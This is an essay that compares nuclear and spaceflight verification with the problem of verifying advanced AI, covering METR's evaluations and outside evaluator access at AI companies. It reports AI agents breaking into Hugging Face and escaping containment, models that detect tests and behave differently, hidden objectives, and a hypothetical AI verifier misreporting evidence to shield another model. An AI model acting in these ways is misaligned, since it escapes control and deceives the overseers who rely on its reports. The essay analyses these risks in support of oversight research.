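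## What nuclear weapons and spaceflight did when full tests were impossible

Long before AI companies faced this problem, physicists had to judge whether a bomb would destroy more than its target, and space engineers had to judge whether a machine would work on another planet, before anyone could try it. Some of these judgements were right and others were badly wrong.

### Whether a bomb would ignite the air

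At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains that the bomb might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, and the energy they released might make the surrounding air fuse too, spreading the reaction across the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train that summer to discuss it with the physicist Arthur Compton.

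Hans Bethe, who became head of theory at Los Alamos, estimated that the chance of a bomb igniting the atmosphere was very low. He later said that he "didn't believe it from the first minute", according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. But when the first bomb exploded in July 1945, in the Trinity test in New Mexico, nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. The fullest written argument against ignition came a year later, in a report known as LA-602 by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller, who had raised the concern.

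They compared two rates. A fusion reaction can spread through air only if the hot air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy as radiation. They called the ratio of the two the safety factor:

safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy gain.

If the factor is above 1 at every temperature, the air cools faster than the reaction heats it, and the reaction dies out. The energy loss was fairly easy to calculate, because hot electrons give off X-rays, which pass through the air. The energy gain depended on the fusion rate, which had not been measured, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they touched, and that every reaction would release as much useful energy as the most dangerous one.

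Even on these assumptions, the safety factor never fell below about 1.6. It came that low only at around 100 billion degrees, whereas a bomb heats the air to a few million. A factor of 1.6 is a thin margin when life on Earth is at stake, but a second margin was far larger. To keep the reaction going, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius, because the particles from each fusion travel roughly that far before they lose their energy. This would take the energy from completely fissioning about 1,500 tonnes of material, and the physicists thought that at most 1 per cent of a bomb's energy would heat the air in this way. The Trinity bomb fissioned about one kilogram, so it fell short by a factor of more than 100 million.

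Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still ended LA-602 by calling for more work, because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the fusion rates. Alexander Zucker, a scientist who used it, recalled that nobody told him directly why anyone wanted the data. Nitrogen fused less readily than LA-602 had assumed. The physicists had an informal answer within about three years of Teller's question, a written one after four, and the missing measurement after about ten.

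The Manhattan Project scientists never had a probability that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that nobody could derive one from LA-602, the Los Alamos report on the question. But a magazine reported in 1959 that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that calculations had put it slightly lower. When Kent asked Bethe about this figure through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up, and said it was far too large.

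If Compton did mean it, he was accepting a considerable risk. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone meant about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations. Kent found similar confusion in physicists' assessment, half a century later, of whether a new particle collider at Brookhaven could destroy the Earth. They found their theoretical arguments convincing, but they also said that an upper limit of roughly one in 10,000 on the probability left a comfortable margin of error. They withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it. He wants people with no stake in an experiment to help agree on an acceptable risk well before anyone wants to run it.

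### The lithium that was supposed to be inert

*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) compares the nitrogen calculation with one that went wrong. In March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation and caused deaths whose number is still disputed.

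The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers counted on this. They thought the lithium-7, about 60 per cent of the lithium in the bomb, would play no useful part, because it would absorb neutrons and turn into something that decays far too slowly to matter in an explosion. But a fast enough neutron breaks lithium-7 apart:

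lithium-7 + neutron → helium-4 + tritium + neutron.

This supplied extra tritium and left a neutron over to cause further reactions.

The United States had already exploded a hydrogen bomb in 1952, but it used liquid deuterium as its fuel, so its success was no evidence about lithium. Castle Bravo's designers knew at least as much nuclear physics as the authors of LA-602. They treated an uncertain reaction differently, giving it a rate of nearly zero where Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had given theirs the highest rate they could justify. A crude calculation shows what the more cautious policy would have done here. If 40 per cent of the lithium was expected to yield 6 megatons, and all of it might behave in the same way, the possible yield was

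6 / 0.4 = 15 megatons.

The exact match is luck, since a bomb's yield is not simply proportional to the amount of lithium in it. But with this calculation, the organisers would have known to prepare for a much larger explosion.

Nielsen is glad that physicists were wrong about the lithium and right about the nitrogen. The difference wasn't entirely luck, because the nitrogen calculation used pessimistic assumptions, which protect against errors in whatever they are applied to. They don't protect against a reaction that nobody includes, and the designers of Castle Bravo had in effect excluded lithium-7. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's formula allows for this kind of flaw in an argument, which a more precise calculation of the lithium-6 yield would not have exposed.

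### Certifying weapons without exploding them

The United States ran its last full nuclear test in September 1992 but kept its weapons. Its laboratories therefore needed another way to support the claim that each type would still work when used and would not go off by accident. The weapons contain thousands of parts that age, and some must be replaced with parts made by new methods.

The resulting programme, stockpile stewardship, combines several kinds of evidence. Technicians take apart a sample of weapons every year to look for defects. Researchers test components separately, set off conventional explosives around amounts of plutonium too small to sustain a chain reaction, and simulate whole explosions on supercomputers. Since the mid-1990s, the directors of the three weapons laboratories and the head of US Strategic Command have used this evidence to assess the stockpile each year and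 judge whether the country needs to resume testing.

To put the evidence together, the laboratories compare margins with uncertainties. Suppose that the first stage of a weapon has to release at least 5 units of energy to set off the second, and that simulations predict 8. The margin is 8 − 5 = 3. If the prediction could be wrong by 1 unit and the threshold by 0.5, the total uncertainty, added up cautiously, is 1.5. The ratio is

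margin / uncertainty = 3 / 1.5 = 2.

A ratio above 1 means that the first stage should work even if both errors are as large as the researchers think possible. Suppose that ageing lowers the predicted energy to 7, and that the researchers are less sure how aged parts behave, so the prediction could be wrong by 1.5 units. The margin and the uncertainty are then both 2, so the ratio is 1 and the largest errors would use up the whole margin. The laboratory can replace parts to increase the margin or run experiments to reduce the uncertainty.

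The ratio is only as good as the list of uncertainties behind it. If the organisers of Castle Bravo had prepared for up to 10 megatons and believed their forecast of 6 was accurate to within 2, they would also have calculated a ratio of 2. The actual yield would still have exceeded their limit by half.

The main tools took a long time to build.

| Tool | Use | When it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers | Simulating an explosion in detail | A trillion operations a second in 1996, over 100 trillion by 2005 |
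| Underground experiments in Nevada | Shocking plutonium without a chain reaction | First experiment in 1997 |
| DARHT, an X-ray facility at Los Alamos | Photographing the inside of a mock weapon as it implodes | One X-ray beam in 1999, both together in 2009 |
| National Ignition Facility in California | Using lasers to create conditions like those in a weapon | Finished in 2009, more fusion energy out than laser energy in by December 2022 |

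The laboratories could certify weapons while they waited for these tools because they already had the results of 1,054 US nuclear tests. Researchers simulated old tests and adjusted the simulations until they reproduced the measurements. Some of the adjustments stood in for physics that nobody yet understood. A simulation tuned this way is most reliable for designs close to the ones that produced the data, so the laboratories try to keep refurbished weapons close to the originals. Nobody has used a programme like this to approve a new kind of weapon without earlier nuclear tests to check the simulations against.

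Researchers also worried that plutonium might deteriorate as it aged. To find out early, they mixed in a more radioactive form that made samples age more than ten times as fast. In 2006, independent scientists reviewed the evidence and concluded that the plutonium in most types of weapon should last at least a century. The method worked because radioactive decay causes the ageing, and physicists know how to speed up the damage. It isn't clear what the equivalent would be for an AI model that might behave differently once it became more capable.

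The programme's success is also partly inferred. Year after year, the laboratories have reported that the stockpile doesn't need a nuclear test, and their reasons have become more detailed, but nobody has exploded an old weapon from the stockpile since 1992 to check.

### Two lost probes and a landing

The record of spacecraft failures is more public. NASA approved Mars Observer in 1984 and launched it in September 1992. The $813 million probe went silent three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. According to *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, the best guess is that small amounts of fuel and oxidiser vapour leaked through a valve during the eleven-month flight, collected in the feed lines, and exploded when the engine was restarted. Engineers could have shaken the probe and put it in a vacuum chamber, but they could not have reproduced eleven months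 of weightlessness on Earth.

*Mars*, a December 1999 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, puts more of the blame on manufacturing defects and inspection mistakes. Both accounts can be true, since a better valve or a more careful inspection might have prevented a leak that no ground test would have revealed. NASA couldn't settle the question with data from the probe, because controllers had switched off its transmitter to protect it while the tanks were being pressurized. By the end of 1999, six of the last eight attempts to reach Mars had failed. One of the six, Mars Climate Orbiter, was lost after managers did not act on navigators' repeated warnings that it was off course.

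NASA's Viking 1 landed on Mars in 1976 for a mission planned to last about three months. It was still operating six years later, but its battery was weakening. On 11 November 1982, engineers sent a software update to make the battery last longer, and it accidentally overwrote the program that pointed the antenna. They tried to work out where the antenna might be pointing, but never regained contact. Updates had served the mission well for years, but software can't repair every kind of fault, and this update left engineers unable to send a correction.

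NASA's Curiosity rover landed safely on Mars in August 2012. At about 900 kilograms, it was too heavy for the airbags that had cushioned earlier rovers. Engineers designed a craft that would slow down behind a heat shield, then under a parachute, then on rockets, and then lower the rover to the ground on cords. A radio signal took about 14 minutes to reach Earth and the landing took about seven, so nobody could step in if something went wrong.

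NASA also couldn't rehearse Curiosity's landing on Earth, because gravity on Mars is about 38 per cent as strong and the air is only about 1 per cent as dense. Instead, it tested the parts of the landing separately. Engineers opened the parachute in a wind tunnel, flew the radar on a helicopter and a fighter jet, and simulated thousands of landings with different winds, air densities and equipment errors. When the first choice of heat shield material failed in tests, they replaced it. When the rover's motors weren't ready for the 2009 launch, NASA waited 26 months for the planets to line up again. Curiosity landed about 2.4 kilometres from the centre of its target area, nearly eight years after NASA had chosen its instruments.

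NASA used almost the same system to land another rover, Perseverance, in 2021. Littlewood and Strigini's rule for a method that has succeeded every time would give the next landing a 75 per cent chance of success, based on those two landings and no other knowledge. Engineers would be much more confident than that, and their extra confidence has to come from what they know about parachutes, rockets and radar. If a landing had failed, NASA would have lost about $2.5 billion and many people's work, but it could have built another rover.

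### Which of these advantages AI has

The nitrogen calculation, stockpile stewardship and the Curiosity landing relied on much the same resources, though in different proportions.

| Resource | Nitrogen calculation | Stockpile stewardship | Curiosity | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established theory | Nuclear and radiation physics | The same, with some gaps | Mechanics and aerodynamics | None that predicts a model's behaviour from its parameters |
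| List of ways to fail | The energy-releasing reactions possible in air | Defects found in decades of tests and inspections | Faults in each stage of the landing | Incomplete, and drawn from weaker models |
| Margin | More than 100 million in the heat required | Estimated for each critical part | Estimated by simulation | Measurable for some safeguards, not for a model's aims |
| Past data | None on the key reaction | 1,054 nuclear tests | Six earlier US landings | Plentiful, but from weaker models |

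A project can do without one of these if the others are good enough. LA-602 had no data on nitrogen fusion, but it had good theory and an enormous margin. The weapons laboratories had gaps in their theory but a great deal of data. Castle Bravo's designers had the theory, but a mistake in their list of reactions ruined the forecast.

AI developers can sometimes copy LA-602's method of exaggerating the danger, by assuming that a model wants to cause a catastrophe and asking whether it could. A weak model may clearly be unable to, in which case the developer doesn't need to know what it wants. This is the inability argument used in AI safety cases, and it fails once the pessimistic assumption leads to a frightening result. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were fortunate that their own pessimistic assumptions didn't. They could also rely on conservation of energy, which limits what any reaction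 in the air can do, even one they had misunderstood. Nobody knows of a comparable law that limits what a very capable AI system could achieve by persuading people or finding flaws in software.

The ratio of margin to uncertainty can also be useful for safeguards around a model. Suppose the fastest attack on a company's network would take 60 minutes, give or take 10, and staff can detect and stop it in 20 minutes, give or take 5. The margin is 40 minutes, the combined uncertainty is 15, and the ratio is about 2.7. However, the 60-minute estimate would come from attackers the company had already seen, and a more capable model might be faster. Nobody can calculate such a ratio for a hidden objective, because there is no agreed quantity to measure and no known threshold at which it becomes dangerous.

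Nielsen's essay gives a reason to expect the list of failures to become less complete. He thinks very capable AI would speed up the discovery of dangerous technologies that nobody now suspects, while society's defences would improve only as fast as its institutions allow. A developer might then have to account for consequences that depend on science the model hasn't done yet, whereas the designers of Castle Bravo only had to account for reactions among materials they had chosen.

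### Is the comparison damning?

NASA lost Mars Observer despite all that it knew. Yudkowsky compares today's AI companies to alchemists, who had no working theory. On his view, companies that lack most of what NASA had should expect to do much worse.

The opposing view is that experiments are easier to run on AI than on spacecraft. NASA had one Mars Observer, and an opportunity to launch to Mars comes only about every 26 months. An AI developer can make a thousand copies of a model, put each in the same situation with one detail changed, record every number inside the network as it runs, and restore the original afterwards. If engineers had been able to fly a thousand copies of Mars Observer for eleven months, they would probably have found and fixed the leak. Carlsmith relies on this advantage when he argues that a first attempt with AI could succeed. Researchers have already used it to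 build dozens of models with known faults and measure how often auditors find them.

Cheap experiments can make up for some of the missing theory. Engineers used wind tunnels long before they could calculate airflow around a complicated shape, and an AI developer can likewise learn much about how a model behaves without being able to derive it from the parameters. A developer who runs many varied experiments may also find failures that nobody had listed, which a space agency with one probe can hardly do.

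But the experiments have to include the conditions that matter. Physicists could have studied lithium-7 with fast neutrons in a laboratory for a tiny fraction of Castle Bravo's cost, but they had no reason to suspect it, and a cheaper experiment would not have given them one. For Mars Observer, the missing condition was a long flight in zero gravity, which engineers could at least describe. For a capable AI system, the missing condition may be a real opportunity to take control, which a developer can't safely give to even one of the thousand copies.

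Nitrogen, lithium and leaking valves also behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing them. A physicist who measures a fusion rate at Oak Ridge can use it to predict what will happen in a nuclear explosion over the Pacific. An AI model that detects a test may behave differently outside it, and a thousand copies of the model may all detect the same test. Being able to run many copies gives AI developers a real advantage over NASA in finding accidental faults, but much less of an advantage in finding faults that a model has an incentive to hide.

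## How long it takes to build verification capacity

The United States spent more than a decade building the machines it uses to certify nuclear weapons, and relied on data from past nuclear tests in the meantime. AI developers are in a harder position because their models change every few months, so a verification method that takes three years to build has to work on the models that exist when it is finished.

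### What capacity consists of

An outside evaluator needs staff, instruments, access to models, computing power and standards, as well as legal authority if a company refuses to cooperate. Money buys some of these faster than others. METR, a non-profit evaluator, raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* that it was still struggling to hire enough researchers. AI companies probably want to hire many of the same people, and Barnes herself worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before founding METR in 2022.

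Staff need instruments, such as test tasks, probes and proof checkers, and can't use most of them without access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two people from METR and one from another non-profit went to OpenAI to investigate. They had two days on site at first, and six in total after two more invitations. They had so much material to review that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents.

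Computing power limits how much evaluators can examine. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October 2026, the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth each used at least $23,000. An outside team of six using AI at the median rate would need $14,400 a day, or about $1.2 million over four months of working days.

Without standards, two evaluators can measure the same models and get different results. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set of tasks it uses to track AI progress. Its estimate of how quickly models had been improving since 2023 rose by about 20 per cent, mostly because the tasks had changed. METR concluded that it needed to define more carefully which tasks the set should represent. It also replaced its own testing software with Inspect, a free program from the UK's AI Security Institute that many other groups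 use.

Laws also take time to put into practice. California passed SB 53, its law on frontier AI, in September 2025. The law lets companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and gives government bodies powers to check their claims. More than a year later, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Trust but Verify* that California still had to make basic choices about how to apply the law, including which companies to cover, how detailed their safety plans should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Singer and colleagues say that California will also need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem, since a state can't verify much without people able to do the work.

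Building verification capacity takes longer when one part depends on another. Suppose a country needs two years to train staff, two to build instruments and one to pass a law. It can be ready in two years if it does all three at once, but needs five if it does them one after another. Some waiting is hard to avoid, because evaluators learn what instruments they need by working with real models.

### Observed lead times

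The table compares the time people have spent building capacity with the time they need to use it. One entry is an 11-week investigation of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR published the investigation in November 2026, and The Indian Express describes it in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

| What people built or did | Time taken | Source |
|---|---|---|
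| An evaluation institute: METR, from its founding in 2022 to employee-like access at Anthropic in October 2026 | About 4 years | Business Standard, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) |
| A task suite: from METR's public call for tasks in December 2023 to its first published results in March 2025 | 15 months | METR |
| A verified program: the seL4 kernel and its proof | About 25 person-years | Trustworthy Systems |
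| A large proof in mathematics: the Kepler conjecture, from January 2003 to August 2014 | More than 11 years | Xataka |
| A law: California's SB 53, from its passage to working rules | More than a year, and unfinished | Singer and colleagues |
| One investigation inside a company | 11 weeks | The Indian Express |
| One stress test of a company's monitors, by one or two outsiders | 3 weeks | METR |

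An evaluator who already has trained staff and working instruments can do useful work in weeks. METR's two stress tests in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, both found new vulnerabilities. But anyone who starts hiring and building only when they need a result will be years late. The seL4 figure measures total labor, so a team of five would have needed about five years if the work divided evenly.

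### How models outgrew METR's tasks

METR's task suite is the clearest example of an instrument that stopped working because models improved. METR gives an AI agent programming, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and compares its results with how long skilled people took on the same tasks. It then fits a curve of the form

P(success on a task that takes a person time t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

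where b controls how steeply success falls as the tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is called the 50 per cent time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the horizon measures how difficult a task is. It doesn't measure how long an agent can work by itself, and agents usually finish much faster than people do.

To estimate h, METR needs some tasks that the agent usually completes and some that it usually fails. By 2026, METR was running out of tasks that agents usually failed. Its enlarged suite had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that 5 of the 228 tasks would take 16 hours or longer. Within weeks of releasing the suite, METR described it as "nearly saturated" in its *Progress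 Report* (2026).

The estimates then became very imprecise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. On 8 May, METR added a horizon estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

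METR could have predicted this fairly well. In January, it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes. Sixteen hours is three times that, or about 1.6 doublings, so the suite had roughly

1.6 × 89 ≈ 140 days

left from the time of that model. METR had added Opus 4.5 to its records on 19 December 2025 and posted the notice 140 days later. The exact match is luck, because the range for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, but even a rough forecast would have shown that METR needed new tasks within the year.

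Making longer tasks is slow and expensive. Lee points out that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Many programmers would also have to leave their jobs to do it. Long tasks in ordinary work depend on other people and have goals that change, so it's often unclear whether someone has done them well.

METR found partial replacements. In April 2026, it reported early results from MirrorCode, a benchmark of programming tasks that take weeks, on which AI agents had rewritten a 16,000-line program. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new version of METR's main measurement on 20 November, more than six months after the notice. The new version has much longer tasks than the old suite and more open-ended ones that require judgement, according to Newsroom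 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Ten days later, METR published *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), for which it gave people different AI models and measured how much faster they finished the same piece of research. This method doesn't require tasks that are too hard for the model, so models should outgrow it less easily.

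### How far models could move during a three-year programme

If the horizon doubles every D months, it grows during a programme of L months by a factor of

2^(L/D).

The result for a three-year programme depends heavily on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Doublings in three years | Growth in the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months, METR's original estimate for 2019 to 2025 | 5.1 | About 35 times |
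| 4 months, a more recent estimate | 9 | 512 times |
| 89 days, METR's January 2026 estimate of the trend since 2024 | 12.3 | About 5,000 times |

Suppose METR started building a task suite now that had to be hard enough in three years. If the horizon starts at 16 hours and doubles every seven months, the suite needs tasks of about 560 hours, or 14 working weeks. Timing one person on one such task would cost at least $28,000. If the horizon doubles every four months, the suite needs tasks of 8,192 hours, which is more than four working years, so a person who started one now would not finish before the three years were up. Long before that point, evaluators would have to measure something other than the length of tasks people can complete.

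These forecasts rest on trends that could change, but the estimate of the past doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. A consistent error in timing people could make each horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but it would affect old and new models alike and leave the trend much as it was. The trend could be wrong if METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

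A 512-fold increase in a model's time horizon does not make it 512 times as capable or as dangerous. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The horizon is also measured mainly on software tasks with clear instructions and automatic marking. METR expects horizons for other kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude, and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

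In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that forecasters have made far too much of METR's trend. He says that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work, and that the gap between the forecasts and the data is growing. OpenAI's figures support at least the claim about shorter tasks. In October, its agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which suggests a 50 per cent horizon of two or three hours for that work. METR had measured horizons several times as long in the spring.

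The harm a model could do depends on what it has access to, what it is disposed to do and how well people have protected the systems around it. A model with a very long time horizon could be harmless in a sound sandbox, and a verified sandbox might stay sound while the horizon doubled many times. But a small increase in ability could be disastrous if it let the model break out. The doubling-time arithmetic is most useful for estimating when an evaluation will stop working, and agreed limits on capability could delay that.

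### What building late cost OpenAI

OpenAI improved much of its monitoring and containment after its agents had already broken into Hugging Face in July 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that after the break-in, OpenAI stopped its strongest models from doing any research work that involved running code or using tools with internet access. It later reviewed this work case by case before letting it resume.

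OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, while staff strengthened the research environments and tried to break into them. It held back its largest planned training run for longer, until smaller runs had provided more evidence about how the models behaved, and started it on 28 August. Much other research remained on hold until staff could move it to more secure systems. OpenAI gave priority to moving its safety research, which suggests that the disruption had affected some safety research too. It said the new standards caused significant costs and delays.

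OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring also adds 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it watches. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of trouble. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work, so a real attack could continue for about an hour after the first sign.

The summer's work helped OpenAI's monitors catch the DNS failure in September quickly, but it hadn't closed every route out, and the company had to stop again for 11 days. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has also sued the company, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

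A wealthy company that controls its own systems can evidently build a lot in a few weeks if it stops other work. OpenAI's researchers spent 77 per cent more working weeks on safety and alignment in September than in January, and the growth sped up after the break-in. This response was quick compared with the times in the lead-time table. But OpenAI learned what it needed from a failure that it survived, and it mostly added containment and monitoring, which engineers already know how to build. Two weeks of extra effort would not have produced a reliable test for a hidden objective.

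### Can AI shorten the wait?

AI has already shortened some of the longest lead times. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took days, while the human project on the Kepler conjecture took years. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers found their own fixes for ten common faults. In both cases, the AI could check its progress, using a proof checker in the first and public benchmarks in the second.

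The pilot METR published on 30 November also used this kind of work. People had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot tested only one task, and METR's notes go through less review than its research posts.

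AI does much worse when nobody can check the result automatically. For its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. At OpenAI, agents working alone succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent of tasks in writing code for the systems that run its models. Designing a good evaluation is among the hardest parts of verification, so this weakness limits how much time AI can save.

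Other parts of a programme don't depend on research speed at all. Suppose three years of work consist of one year of programming and analysis, and two years of hiring people, negotiating access and timing them on long tasks. If AI makes the first part 1.8 times as fast, the programme takes

2 + 1/1.8 ≈ 2.6 years.

AI also helps companies build stronger models. In an investigation at Anthropic, METR found that the company's models' benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. If AI speeds up verification and development equally, the horizon will double as many times before a new method is ready as it would without AI's help. It will double fewer times only if AI speeds up verification more than development.

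The harder problem is deciding whether to trust an AI verifier's reports. In the Hugging Face investigation, the researchers acknowledged that their agents were less reliable than people and had much worse judgement. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". As far as anyone knows, these errors were not deliberate, but they are still hard to catch.

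People could check a sample of an AI's work. Suppose an AI summarises 10,000 records, and investigators check 300 of the summaries and find them all accurate. By the 3/n rule for clean trials, as many as 100 of the 10,000 summaries could still be wrong. If only one record contains the crucial evidence, the sample had a 3 per cent chance of including it. An AI could protect the model under investigation by misreporting that record and summarising the other 9,999 accurately.

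Using an older, more trusted model as the verifier reduces this risk, but the older model will miss more as the models it checks improve. METR had agents try to carry out a hidden extra task while another model watched them, and found that the watching model's accuracy depended on how strong it was compared with the agent. For now, AI is most useful where a simple program or a person can confirm its work, such as writing a proof, running a test or finding a break in a sandbox. People who use an AI's judgement as evidence that another AI is safe need some independent reason to trust that judgement.

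### Which capacity keeps its value

Some verification capacity stays useful whatever companies build next. People who have learned to investigate one model can investigate another. Proof tools work for any program whose purpose people can specify. Agreements about access also outlast particular models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for a secure on-site workspace, settling disputes and publication, all of which a company could reuse for each new model.

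Other capacity is tied to the models it was built for. A probe reads the activations of one network, so researchers must retrain it for the next. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning became less useful with GPT-6 Astra, which writes down less of its reasoning. METR's original suite took 15 months to build and, even with the January additions, could measure the strongest models for only about 14 months after its release.

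Shared software falls somewhere between the two. METR built its first testing program in 2023 and replaced it with Inspect after about three years. Both programs gave very similar results on the new tasks, so METR lost little by switching. Re-measuring old models was harder. METR re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because companies had withdrawn some and others would have needed different software to use tools.

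Governments and donors should therefore start with trained staff, secure access and proof tools, because these take years to build and are worth having even if forecasts about AI turn out to be wrong. Instruments for particular models need a steady replacement budget. In February, METR announced that its new task suite was nearly exhausted. It was already planning longer tasks, but didn't publish the next version until November. An evaluator could avoid such gaps by starting work on each replacement when the current instrument comes into use.

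### Who was checking by late 2026

In February and March 2026, several AI companies gave METR access to their strongest internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR needed the companies' approval to publish their private information. By autumn, two companies had agreed to let outside evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic has said that such evaluators need expertise and independence, which includes holding no shares in the company they evaluate.

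NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the arrangements Anthropic announced on 15 October. Anthropic is developing three levels of access for outside evaluators. Only evaluators at the lowest level need its approval to publish. Anthropic can require narrow redactions from those at the upper two levels, who may challenge the redactions publicly. OpenAI announced its own agreements on 16 November.

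| Company | Evaluator | Work | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Assess risks, with six staff and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk teams | No customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Review the part of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Needs approval to publish |
| Anthropic | Faculty, owned by Accenture | Evaluate models and try to break their safeguards | At an early stage, with narrower access than METR |
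| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Look for covert subversion, with six staff for four months | OpenAI selects which employees it can interview |
| OpenAI | METR | Assess alignment in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and test its monitors | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Only models, documents and researchers approved in advance |
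| OpenAI | Goodfire | Study the inside of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Mother Jones argues that OpenAI's assessments are not truly independent because the company controls too much of what the assessors see. Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI chose credible evaluators without being forced to. But he points out that Sam Altman promised access like an employee's, which these agreements do not provide. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. Both criticisms seem fair, though the access is far better than six days on site.

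The right to publish matters as much as access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work essential. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it weakens the conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

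Even an evaluator with good access may be unable to show readers the evidence they need to judge its conclusions. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and found no sign of a major bottleneck ahead. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic had the analysis of possible bottlenecks removed from the public version of METR's report. METR told readers that some of the findings most important to its conclusions about risk were missing.

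There are also few evaluators. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's team at OpenAI total twelve people, and both companies keep training new models while the evaluators work. Apollo's four months at OpenAI are about as long as the time horizon takes to double on the recent trend, so by the time Apollo's reports come out, OpenAI may well be using a stronger model than the ones Apollo examined.

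## Holding back capability until verification catches up

When models improve faster than evaluators can build tools to test them, a company can pay for more evaluation or delay the next model. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith calls such a delay "capability restraint" and lists it with safety progress and risk evaluation as one of three factors in developing advanced AI safely. Carlsmith now works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. In November 2026, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic published proposals for capability restraint.

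### A limit, a milestone and a stop

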